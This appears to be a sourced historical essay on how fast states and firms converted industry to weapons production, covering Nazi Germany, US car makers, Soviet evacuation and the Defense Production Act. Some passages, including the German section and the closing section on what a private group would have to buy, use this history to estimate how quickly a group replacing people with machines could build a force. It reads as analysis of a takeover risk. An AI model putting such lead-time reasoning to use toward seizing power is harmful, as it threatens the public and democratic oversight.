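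Richard Overy has long argued that Hitler was preparing for a much larger war in the mid-1940s, and that war came in 1939, before the preparations were complete. He attributes low output to poor organisation rather than modest aims. Tooze puts more weight on physical limits, arguing that by early 1939 the regime had reached the limits of its economy for the third time, and that Hitler chose war partly because Britain, France and the United States were about to outbuild him. In *Counting the Cost*, a review of Tooze's book, Overy calls the arguments over mobilisation persistent.

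Later archival work counts against the Survey's view that Germany planned for short wars. Scherner (2012), in *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?*, finds that arms purchases stagnated between 1937 and 1939 while investment in munitions plants grew considerably. A government counting on a few short campaigns would have had less reason to spend scarce steel on factories that would deliver weapons only years later. Scherner also reports that most scholars no longer believe Germany had planned to fight short wars.

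The Survey relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, including Speer, who took over armaments in February 1942 and had a strong incentive to make the earlier armaments effort look lax. Budraß and colleagues point out that his ministry's production index started from two unusually poor months in early 1942 and left out the substantial growth between 1938 and 1940.

The best evidence for the Survey's view is that Germany built 39,275 aircraft in 1944, nearly five times as many as in 1939, which is hard to square with an economy already at its limit before the war. But Budraß and colleagues show that most of the aircraft firms they studied had greatly expanded their plant and workforce during the war, and that factories in occupied countries were supplying parts and whole aircraft. The shift to small fighters also inflated the 1944 count. On balance, the low output of the late 1930s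 looks more like the result of shortages and long-term investment than of a half-hearted effort, especially since the government spent 17 per cent of national product on its armed forces in peacetime.

### What the regime inherited

Germany in 1933 shows that a new ruler can take over a modern state without mass-producing weapons first. Hitler's government destroyed its organised opposition within six months, when rearmament had barely begun. It needed large numbers of tanks and aircraft to fight other countries. Tooze writes that under the original 1933 programme, Germany would spend about four years building a defensive force and then build an offensive one, with France and its allies as the expected enemy.

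But Hitler inherited a great deal. The civil service, the courts and the police mostly went on working for the new government. The army's 100,000 men were long-serving professionals, whose officers could train a much larger force. The army had secretly tested banned weapons in the Soviet Union since the 1920s, and in the last years of the republic it was already planning to expand to 21 divisions. This was a kind of latent capacity, though more in people and plans than in machinery. Aircraft production also had an existing base. The official list for 1933 that Chambon found already included 30 supplier plants, from companies including Junkers, Daimler-Benz and BMW. Even so, Germany needed more than six years to reach 8,000 aircraft a year.

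Another reason the regime could do without new weapons in 1933 was that hundreds of thousands of militiamen wanted it to win, and policemen and soldiers obeyed or stood aside. A small group that hoped to replace such people with machines could not rely on people in the same way. It would have to take over machines that someone else had already built, or wait until its own were built.

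## The American car industry's conversion to war production, 1940–1944

In 1940 the United States led the world in mass-producing cars but still built aircraft largely by hand. Car companies went on to make an enormous quantity of weapons, but much of the work took place in new buildings with new machines, rather than on the old car assembly lines, as the popular story has it. Large-scale output usually came two years or more after the decision to produce. This suggests that having enough car factories would not by itself let a country build a large armed force quickly.

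American military aircraft output more than tripled in 1941 and then grew by a smaller factor each year until 1944. Monthly figures from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of statistical tables from the Army Air Forces, show the slowdown more precisely than the annual totals:

| Month | Aircraft accepted | Multiple of previous December | Doubling time | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | 838 | – | – | 7 |
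| December 1941 | 2,464 | 2.9 | 8 months | 94 |
| December 1942 | 5,489 | 2.2 | 10 months | 391 |
| December 1943 | 8,781 | 1.6 | 18 months | 1,189 |
| December 1944 | 6,585 | 0.75 | output fell | 852 |

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. Factories first reached that rate in August 1942, 27 months later. Monthly output peaked at 9,086 aircraft in March 1944, just before requirements were cut.

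### Orders from Britain and France

American factories had a head start because Britain and France were already buying from them. The two countries ordered more than 1,500 aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939. Britain took over the French contracts when France fell, and by the end of September 1940 it planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, British and French spending may have brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year.

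That is a historian's estimate rather than a calculation, but the growth in floor space makes it plausible. Aircraft, engine and propeller plants expanded from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million in January 1941. British and French investment provided 6.3 million square feet at the ten main companies, equal to about two-fifths of the increase. This investment also roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the US government began its own large programme in June 1940.

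This head start meant that the Air Corps waited longer for its own aircraft. In March 1940 it agreed to let the Allies buy its latest models. In exchange, manufacturers had to improve their designs at little or no cost to the government, and the Allies promised to report how the aircraft performed in combat.

The United States had done much less to prepare its car industry. Army officers had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half of them for particular weapons, but their plans assumed a far smaller programme than the one that began in 1940. The War Department also wanted to place "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making an unfamiliar weapon. Aircraft manufacturers feared new competitors and opposed such orders for car makers. Most of the Air Corps' money for educational orders came only in 1941, by which time British car makers had been building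 aircraft engines for about three years.

### Why car makers were slow to convert

In October 1940 William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to organise production for the government, asked the car companies to make parts for 12,000 bombers with the factories and tools they already had. But the companies were having their best years since 1929, and none would give up its place in the car market unless its competitors did the same. They asked instead for new factories and tools, and the government paid for most of them.

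Car companies and union leaders disagreed about how much of the industry's existing equipment could make weapons. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed building 500 fighters a day in car plants, because he believed half their capacity was idle. The companies estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of their machine tools could be converted, while union leaders and machine-tool makers estimated about half. By June 1942 about 66 per cent of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work, so the companies' estimate had been far too low.

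That does not show that Reuther's plan would have worked. He had assumed the industry could keep making cars as usual, but by June 1942 it had stopped. The plan also centred on fighters when the Air Corps was short of bombers, and it depended on freezing a 1940 design, which would soon have been out of date.

The car industry made few weapons in 1941. Its war products were worth a quarter as much as its cars and trucks, and more than half of them were vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little conversion. When the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war that December, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered an aircraft. The government halted car production at the end of January 1942, and by June the industry had finished most of its conversion.

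Those five months give a misleading idea of the lead time, because a factory that has changed its tools still has to learn to use them. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives average times from the start of work to full operation:

| Task | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months (18 to the first acceptable aircraft) |
| Switch a working plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
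| Build a new aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expand a plant already in production | 21 months |

Converting an existing engine factory saved almost no time over building a new one, because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up a new plant. Even a company that already made aircraft needed more than two years to change models, although it could usually keep building the old model in the meantime.

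Three years after June 1940, the military was accepting 7,061 aircraft a month, 78 per cent of the eventual peak. This was closer to Knudsen's forecast than to a more optimistic one reported in *Time* in 1940. Knudsen expected to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. The estimate in *Time* was that car companies could build new plants for aircraft parts and engines and reach quantity production in a year to 18 months.

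### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, became the most famous American war factory. It made the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps planned for Ford to supply 100 "knock-down" kits a month, sets of large sections that Consolidated and Douglas would assemble at new plants in Texas and Oklahoma.

In January 1941 Edsel Ford, the company's president, and Charles Sorensen, its head of manufacturing, visited San Diego. In *Willow Run's Glory Days*, Sherman and Shackman describe Sorensen's overnight sketch of a plant that would finish a bomber every hour, employ an estimated 100,000 workers and cost $200 million. Consolidated's president offered Ford a contract for 1,000 wing sections, but Sorensen refused to make anything less than the whole aircraft. The story seems to come largely from Sorensen's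 memoirs, so it may flatter him, but the government did soon enlarge the plan to include complete bombers.

The dates below come mainly from *Chronology*, a list of events in a book about the plant, and the monthly output figures for 1943 come from Sherman and Shackman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | The Air Corps sends Ford letters of intent |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
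| Spring 1941 | The government raises the plan to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month |
| November 1941 | Production work begins |
| 10 September 1942 | The plant produces its first B-24 |
| January 1943 | 31 aircraft |
| February 1943 | A Senate committee under Harry Truman investigates the delays |
| April 1943 | Ford agrees to move some of the work to subcontractors |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft; employment peaks at 42,506 |
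| August 1943 | The Army Air Forces confront Ford over missed schedules |
| September 1943 | Army procurement officers suggest a government takeover |
| August 1944 | 428 complete bombers, the highest monthly total |
| June 1945 | Ford builds its last B-24 |

Ford took almost 19 months from the letters of intent to produce the first bomber, and 42 months to reach peak production. Sherman and Shackman give Ford's net output for 1942 as 56 aircraft, most of which other companies assembled. This helps explain why *Aircraft and Equipment* counts only 24 complete bombers from Willow Run that year. The plant delivered 1,291 complete bombers in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944.

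Publicity greatly overstated the progress of production. *Ford Bomber Plant*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1942, said that full-scale production was due to start on 1 May, two months ahead of schedule. The first bomber was still four months away, and mass production was more than a year away.

Ford's claim to have built a bomber every 63 minutes is also easy to misread, because it counts only working hours. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, says employees worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, and produced 453 aircraft in 468 hours, or one every 62 minutes. It dates this to April 1944, but Sherman and Shackman date it to March, as does another of the museum's pages, *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*.

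At its peak in August 1944, the plant built 428 bombers, an average of one every 104 minutes counting every hour of the month, or one every 66 minutes if it worked 468 hours. The figure of 453 aircraft probably includes kits, because it is higher than the plant's best month for complete bombers.

*Problems of Accelerating Aircraft Production During World War II*, a Harvard study from 1947, compared how long heavy bomber plants took to build their fifth and thousandth aircraft. A thread by swampyankee and others on an aviation forum reproduces the figures:

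| Plant | Bomber | Months to 5th | Months to 1,000th | 5th to 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle | B-17 | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | B-24 | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Douglas, Long Beach | B-17 | 14 | 31 | 17 |
| Lockheed, Burbank | B-17 | 14 | 32 | 18 |
| North American, Dallas | B-24 | 18 | 34 | 16 |
| Ford, Willow Run | B-24 | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | B-24 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
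| Douglas, Tulsa | B-24 | 23 | 43 | 20 |

Ford's Willow Run plant and Douglas's Tulsa plant were the slowest to start, but Ford then went from its fifth bomber to its thousandth faster than every plant except San Diego. Its methods took a long time to set up, but once they were in place output rose quickly. The comparison slightly overstates Ford's advantage, because Tulsa and Fort Worth were waiting for its kits. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* describes how Consolidated had to send them kits from San Diego while Willow Run struggled.

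By September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month. The government then cut its B-24 order sharply because the war against Japan needed the larger B-29. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the investment in Willow Run was justified, given how little capacity the aircraft companies had. It also reports that some of those companies thought they could have produced as many bombers sooner and more cheaply.

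### Drawings, dies and design changes

Much of Ford's delay came from turning the B-24, a hand-built bomber, into one that inexperienced workers could assemble. Consolidated's workers in San Diego fitted major parts individually and finished the aircraft outdoors, so no two were quite alike. Ford found drawings for only about 80 per cent of the bomber, and many contradicted one another. Consolidated's skilled mechanics could fill the gaps from experience, but Ford's new employees could not. Ford redrew the whole aircraft, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. According to a forum thread, when North American received Ford's drawings for its Dallas plant, it rejected them and drew its own.

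Redesign sometimes made parts much simpler to build. Consolidated built one landing-gear pivot from tubes and plates held together by nearly a hundred welds, each of which needed an X-ray. Ford replaced it with three large castings.

Sherman and Shackman say Ford also made more than 30,000 metal dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into parts, and compare this to the work of eight or nine car model changes. The museum says Ford's hard steel dies were precise and long-lasting. But Irving Holley's official history *Buying Aircraft*, as quoted in the forum thread, says Ford made 29,000 dies but used no more than 15,000, and that about 2,400 needed reworking. Both accounts could be true. Ford was used to pressing steel, and aluminium behaved differently, so dies that eventually worked well may have taken several attempts.

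Carmakers' methods also depended on making the same design for a long time, but the Army kept changing the B-24. Rumerman, in *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II*, explains that manufacturers often froze a design to keep the line moving and finished aircraft with known flaws. These aircraft then went to modification centres, where mechanics corrected faults and added equipment for a particular theatre of war.

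The first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. The Army eventually used 28, though never all at once, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. Airlines ran some of them because the aircraft companies were too busy. A change that took minutes on an assembly line could take many hours on a finished aircraft. In one case mechanics spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 to build. A factory could therefore meet its delivery target with bombers that still needed weeks of work before they could be used.

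Willow Run also had trouble housing its workers. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles, and that August the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. The first public dormitories opened only in February 1943, five months after the plant's first bomber. Other companies lacked experienced managers. The five leading airframe firms grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 by the end of 1943.

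### How quickly workers improved

*The Production Record* gives the hours of labour needed to build an airframe at seven plants, including subcontracted work. *Aircraft and Equipment* gives the number each plant had built since the start of 1940. Together they allow a rough estimate of each plant's learning rate under Wright's law. If cumulative output rises from N₁ to N₂ while hours fall from H₁ to H₂, then

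saving per doubling = 1 − (H₂/H₁)^(1/d), where d = log₂(N₂/N₁)

| Aircraft and plant | Built by end of 1942 | Built by end of 1943 | Hours, January 1943 | Hours, January 1944 | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17, Boeing, Seattle | 1,456 | 3,796 | 35,400 | 18,600 | 37% |
| B-24, Consolidated, San Diego | 1,299 | 3,644 | 24,800 | 14,500 | 30% |
| B-25 bomber, North American, Inglewood | 1,290 | 2,543 | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |
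| P-38 fighter, Lockheed, Burbank | 1,471 | 3,684 | 14,800 | 9,600 | 28% |
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Farmingdale | 517 | 3,543 | 22,200 | 9,100 | 27% |
| C-46 transport, Curtiss, Buffalo | 46 | 399 | 113,000 | 49,500 | 23% |
| C-54 transport, Douglas, Santa Monica | 26 | 89 | 142,100 | 62,600 | 37% |

At Farmingdale, for example, cumulative output doubled almost three times in 1943 and hours fell by 59 per cent. All seven rates are fairly high compared with published learning rates. But each rests on only two measurements and, given what Lafond and colleagues found, probably overstates the effect of experience. The hours also appear to exclude work at the modification centres, so they understate the work needed to make an aircraft ready for combat.

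Despite these savings, most of the growth in output must have come from additional labour rather than learning. Across the industry, the airframe weight each employee produced in a day rose 2.6-fold, from 1.05 pounds in July 1941 to 2.70 in July 1944, while annual output by weight grew 12-fold between those years.

### Chrysler's tank arsenal

Chrysler got tanks into production faster than Ford did bombers, and in a new factory. According to *Enough on Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001), Knudsen wanted to mass-produce tanks under one roof. Chrysler had idle space in its car plants but preferred to keep it for cars. If the government owned the tank factory, Chrysler would not be left with it after the war.

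Chrysler's engineers saw a tank for the first time in the summer of 1940, at an Army arsenal in Illinois. They took the drawings back to Detroit and built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. On 15 August the Army signed a contract to build and equip a $21 million plant for Chrysler to run. During construction, the Army replaced the original design with that of a larger tank, the M3. Workers drove the first M3 in April 1941, eight months after the contract, and Chrysler shipped its 500th tank in early December.

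*Chrysler Shipments of War Products* gives the annual totals:

| Year | Tanks shipped | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 (from July) | 729 | – |
| 1942 | 5,056 | 6.9 |
| 1943 | 6,612 | 1.3 |
| 1944 | 5,586 | 0.8 |

The multiplier for 1942 is inflated because Chrysler shipped tanks for only half of 1941. Shipments peaked at 896 in December 1942, 28 months after the contract. (Bos and Talbot give 907 for that month.) In July 1942 the plant switched from the M3 to the M4 Sherman. Chrysler's figures show shipments falling from 405 in July to 200 in August, then recovering to 492 in September, although Bos and Talbot write that the switch did not interrupt production. The plant lost about half a month's output, a small loss for changing to a different tank.

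Tanks were probably easier for a car company than bombers, since they were heavy steel vehicles and the Army supplied the drawings. More than 700 suppliers also helped Chrysler by making parts while the arsenal concentrated on final assembly. The arsenal built 22,234 tanks during the war, about a quarter of the American total of 89,568 reported by WCSX (2018), a Detroit radio station.

### What car companies contributed to aircraft production

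The car industry was most successful with aircraft engines, because they have more in common with car engines than airframes have with car bodies. Car companies made about 56 per cent of the 802,161 aircraft engines that the military accepted between July 1940 and August 1945. General Motors' Allison division, which had made aircraft engines before the war, accounted for about nine percentage points of that share.

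Very little of this war production came from converting existing car factories. Ford built a new engine plant next to its Dearborn works, and Ford's existing tools met only about 10 per cent of the new plant's needs. Studebaker and Chevrolet also built new engine plants. Packard reused an empty plant to make the Merlin engine, which Henry Ford had refused to make because most of the engines would go to Britain.

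The largest engine factory, in Chicago, was run by Chrysler's Dodge division. It had almost as much floor space as the entire American aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The government ordered the factory after Pearl Harbor. It shipped only 15 engines in January 1944, but was shipping 1,229 a month by December.

Licensing helped engine makers expand. Pratt & Whitney let car companies build its designs, while its rival Wright preferred to open its own branches. Wright had made more engine horsepower up to 1941, but Pratt & Whitney and its licensees were well ahead for the rest of the war.

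Car companies built far fewer complete aircraft. General Motors' Eastern Aircraft division built 13,449 planes for the Navy, about twice as many as Ford, although Ford is often described as the only company from outside the aircraft industry to build complete aircraft in quantity. Eastern's planes were much smaller, and by weight Ford built more than twice as much as Eastern up to the end of 1944. The tyre company Goodyear built another 3,940 aircraft.

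Eastern is also a better example of conversion than Willow Run, because its plant at Linden, New Jersey, had assembled cars before the war. Eastern's two assembly plants delivered 26 aircraft in 1942, 2,546 in 1943 and 6,611 in 1944. An existing car plant could produce small aircraft in large numbers, but it needed more than a year to reach that output.

The established aircraft companies assembled most of the rest, and car makers supplied them with parts. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that subcontractors made about 30 per cent of all airframe weight and licensees almost 10 per cent, nearly all of it from car companies. A new factory and a government contract did not guarantee output. Higgins Aircraft in New Orleans, an offshoot of a boat builder, received a plant that cost more than $23 million but completed only two transport aircraft before the war ended.

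## The state powers that moved factories and workers to war production

In October 1940, Knudsen asked American car companies to make bomber parts, but they would not give up their civilian business. By February 1942 they had stopped making cars. Much of the difference came from command powers, a state's legal powers to direct firms, materials, money or workers to war production. These powers were effective at stopping civilian work and reducing companies' financial risk, but did much less to shorten the time needed to learn to make a new product.

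### Compulsory orders and the end of civilian cars

Section 9 of the American draft law of September 1940 let the president order goods from any firm capable of making them, at a price the government considered fair, and required the firm to fill that order before all others. If the firm refused, the army or navy could take over its plant, and the people responsible faced up to three years in prison.

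Most manufacturers preferred to negotiate a contract, so officials rarely seized a plant to get an order filled. The government took over several dozen plants during the war, mostly because of labour disputes. In June 1941 troops occupied North American's aircraft factory at Inglewood, California, to end a strike, and work resumed within days.

The ban on civilian cars affected many more firms. Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry. The board told car makers to stop making civilian cars at the end of that month, though some finished their last ones in early February. American passenger car output fell from about 3.8 million in 1941 to roughly 220,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943.

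The ban also affected suppliers. *The Production Record* reports that many small firms turned down aircraft subcontracts in 1940 and well into 1941. The firms that could convert most easily often had valuable connections with the car industry and did not want to take a risk on arms work. As materials ran short during 1941, government work became a way to get them, and after Pearl Harbor the cuts in civilian production left small firms no choice. By January 1942 some aircraft companies were subcontracting as much as half their work.

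### The Defense Plant Corporation

Companies were also reluctant to pay for factories they might need for only a few years. In the summer of 1940, they waited while Congress debated profit limits and tax rules. A hundred days after Congress provided $400 million for aircraft, the military had ordered only 343 planes. Congress eventually let firms write off the cost of a new war plant against tax over five years instead of 20, but few could finance expansion on the scale Roosevelt wanted.

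The US government created the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940 to finance and own factories for war production. A manufacturer planned the plant it needed, and the army or navy confirmed that the work was necessary. The corporation then paid for the land, buildings and machines and leased them to the manufacturer, often at a nominal rent. The manufacturer ran the plant and usually had an option to buy it after the war. Britain had made a similar arrangement with its car makers in 1936.

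The corporation invested about $7 billion. Its factories, together with plants that the army and navy built directly, gave the federal government roughly 90 per cent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity by the end of the war. It also invested in industries that supplied the aircraft makers, and American aluminium-making capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943.

### Why priority ratings failed

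Orders exceeded the supply of metal, so from 1940 the army and navy attached priority ratings to their contracts. Suppliers had to serve higher-rated customers before lower-rated ones, but a rating did not guarantee that any metal would be left when a customer's turn came.

Procurement officers wanted the top priority rating for their own contracts. As more orders received it, the rating no longer identified the most urgent ones, and officials had to create new grades above the old ones. Manufacturers ordered early and hoarded what they got. In July 1942 shortages of steel plate and of components such as valves and turbines forced cuts in the shipbuilding programme.

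That summer the War Production Board tried having each manufacturer apply directly for its own materials. Officials received a mass of applications and had no reliable way to tell which ones were for the same bomber or ship. *Time* called this arrangement "horizontal" and reported that excessive paperwork eventually made it unworkable.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the War Production Board as its chief planner, produced a replacement within six weeks. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so officials could control most war production by controlling them.

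Every quarter, contractors worked out how much metal they needed and reported it to the agency buying their products. The agencies sent their totals to the board, which compared them with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of it to their subcontractors. A firm then used its allotment to order metal from a mill, much as a person writes a cheque on an account. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), fourteen agencies drew on the supply, including the one for civilian needs.

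Invented figures show how this differed from a queue. Suppose planners want 1,000 bombers, 1,000 tanks and ten warships in one quarter:

| | Steel (tonnes) | Copper (tonnes) | Aluminium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for 1,000 bombers | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Needed for 1,000 tanks | 30,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Needed for 10 warships | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| **Total needed** | **45,000** | **2,000** | **10,000** |
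| **Available** | **38,000** | **1,800** | **8,000** |
| Allotted for 800 bombers | 4,000 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Allotted for 800 tanks | 24,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Allotted for 10 warships | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| **Total allotted** | **38,000** | **1,700** | **8,000** |

Under priority ratings, all three programmes might hold the top grade. If the tank makers ordered first, they would take 30,000 tonnes of steel and leave 8,000. If the shipyards then got 5,000 and the bomber plants 3,000, that would be enough steel for only five ships and 600 bombers, and the bomber plants would have 2,000 tonnes of aluminium they could not use. With allotments, each programme gets its metals in the proportions it needs. The board chose deliberately between tanks and bombers, though it could still choose badly.

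Standard parts such as motors and bearings were harder to fit into the system because one manufacturer might supply hundreds of customers. Firms making these "Class B" products applied directly to the War Production Board, which published a list in December 1942 marking the classes that needed a separate application.

The plan probably reduced hoarding and waste, but it came too late to explain most of the growth in output, though textbooks often credit it with breaking the bottlenecks of 1942. It began operating partially in April 1943 and fully that July. By June the military was already accepting aircraft at 78 per cent of the eventual peak rate.

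### Britain's powers over workers

Britain went further than the United States in directing people to work. On 22 May 1940, with German armies advancing through France, Parliament passed a new Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. It allowed ministers to require people to place themselves, their services and their property at the state's disposal. Ernest Bevin, the trade union leader who had become minister of labour, could now direct almost anyone to any job.

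Bevin used this power cautiously at first, because the government could lose the unions' support if it forced workers into badly run factories. Under the Essential Work Order of March 1941, workers in the industries it covered could not leave, and employers could not dismiss them, without an official's permission. In return, employers had to guarantee a minimum wage and decent conditions. In December 1941 Britain also began to conscript unmarried women in their twenties, who could often choose between the auxiliary services and war work. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress never passed one.

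Labour controls cannot explain much of Britain's surge in aircraft production in 1940, which came months before the Essential Work Order. The government could sometimes act faster as a factory's owner than through emergency law. Beaverbrook transferred Castle Bromwich from Nuffield to Vickers two days before Parliament passed the emergency powers act. He could do this because the government had paid for the factory.

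### The Soviet factories that moved east

The Soviet Union used command powers most drastically, as it was losing its industrial regions to the German army. Two days after Germany invaded in June 1941, the government set up an evacuation council with authority over factories and trains. By the end of November it had sent about 1,500 large enterprises east, many of them to the Urals, along with their machines, engineers and skilled workers.

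The Kharkov factory that designed the T-34 built about 1,560 of the tanks in 1941 before it moved. Its last trains left in October, days before German troops took the city. The staff set up the machines at a railway wagon works in Nizhny Tagil and assembled the first 25 or so tanks there in December, largely from parts they had brought. By about April 1942, six months after leaving, the plant's monthly output had passed its Kharkov peak. It built roughly 5,700 T-34s that year.

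This was much faster than Willow Run, where Ford had to create an organisation from scratch and needed 19 months to finish one bomber. The Soviet engineers already had a working design, tools that fitted it and people who knew how to build it. They also moved into a large plant with its own foundries and power supply.

In July 1942 the government told the Chelyabinsk tractor works, which had taken in machines and workers from Leningrad, to build T-34s as well as heavy tanks. The works finished its first T-34 about a month later. Like Chrysler when it switched to the Sherman, it had the advantage of a finished design and a plant that already made tanks.

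The evacuation also cut Soviet aircraft production from more than 2,300 planes in September 1941 to about 600 in November, because much of the industry was on trains. Workers slept in dugouts or beside their machines. From December 1941, a person who left a war factory without permission could get five to eight years in prison.

### The Defense Production Act

The United States passed its main modern mobilisation law, the Defense Production Act, in September 1950, during the Korean War. It began with seven parts. As Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, explains, Congress let four of them expire in 1953. These had allowed the government to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes the three that remain:

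- **Title I** lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and fill them before other work.
- **Title III** lets the president pay for more capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- **Title VII** covers voluntary agreements between the government and industry, and a reserve of business executives whom the government can call into service.

The president holds most of these powers and has delegated many to department heads. Before using Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one shortage need an act of Congress.

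The government could still place compulsory orders after it lost the power to requisition property under this act. Congress carried the 1940 provision over into the draft law of 1948, and a version of it remains in force. But presidents cannot take a factory simply because they think it necessary. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute.

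The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress acted. Congress extended the act to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and then to 30 September (Congressional Research Service update, February 2026). The next extension moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and the president signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

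The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, to September 2031. The renewal would limit compulsory priorities to declared emergencies and natural disasters, but purchases and subsidies above the threshold would no longer need an act of Congress.

The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act mainly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces awards from a $1 billion fund, including up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million for oil refineries. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured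 industries.

In June 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act so that officials could make voluntary agreements with munitions firms, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Rocket motors and guidance systems were among the worst bottlenecks. The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for the 2027 fiscal year, including $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production.

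The act could also matter for AI software. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the act to make the company drop its limits on military use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Title I clearly lets the government have its orders for an existing product filled first, but it is much less certain whether the government could use it to force a company to change the product.

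### Ventilators in 2020

The best-known recent case of a car company changing products under the act came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors (GM) partnered with Ventec, a small company near Seattle that already made a suitable ventilator, and prepared to build it at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
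| 20 March | GM and Ventec announce that they will work together |
| 27 March | Trump orders officials to use Title I to make GM accept and prioritise ventilator contracts |
| 8 April | The health department orders 30,000 ventilators for $489 million |
| 17 April | GM and Ventec ship the first ventilators from Kokomo |
| 1 June | Deadline for the first 6,132 |
| End of August | GM and Ventec complete the order |

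The first machines left the plant three weeks after Trump's order and nine days after the contract, so GM must have done much of the preparation before it had to. The order may have helped end a dispute between officials and the company over price and numbers. The contract guaranteed GM a buyer for far more machines than Ventec had ever made.

The Kokomo plant could assemble ventilators with hand tools and workers who needed little training. A ventilator is a small device with several hundred parts, and Ventec had already designed and tested this one. Kokomo is therefore limited evidence that a modern car company could convert to weapons within weeks, although it is sometimes cited for that claim. A similar small drone might be comparable if someone else could supply its motors, chips and batteries, but a new missile or humanoid robot would not be.

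### Business initiative or public direction

Historians disagree about how much the state's powers contributed to American output in the Second World War. Arthur Herman, in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), gives most of the credit to businessmen such as Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. In his account, the government did best when it offered companies a profit and let them work out how to make things. Much of the growth did come before the Controlled Materials Plan, and officials in Washington could not have redrawn the B-24's plans for Ford's new workers.

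Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives more weight to the government's role. The government paid for about two-thirds of the new wartime plant, policed profits and took over companies that defied it. Wilson argues that business leaders later played down this role in a long publicity campaign for free enterprise. Paul Koistinen's *Arsenal of World War II* (2004) also treats planning as essential, but finds that the military and executives from large corporations did much of it, so state and business were hard to separate.

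The events of 1940 and 1941 favour Wilson's account of why companies began war production. Arms were profitable but risky, and car makers could earn good profits from cars. They moved in large numbers only after the state had paid for the factories and banned car production. Herman's account better explains what happened inside the plants. The government paid for factories for both Higgins Aircraft and Ford, but only Ford built aircraft in large numbers.

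### What a private group would have to buy

The Defense Production Act gives its powers to an elected president and officials who answer to the president, and major uses leave a public record. Trump's munitions memorandum, for example, became public within five days. The Pentagon also puts priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of orders a year, but few people outside the supply chain notice this routine use. Someone who already controlled the government, as Hitler did when he pressured Junkers, could use such powers to build a force, but a private group would not have them.

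The group could not ban competing products, and a supplier with a rated government order would have to serve the government first. The group would have to outbid other customers for parts, pay suppliers to expand, and attract workers with wages. It would also need its own design or a willing partner such as Ventec. In each of these deals, another company would learn something about what the group was building.

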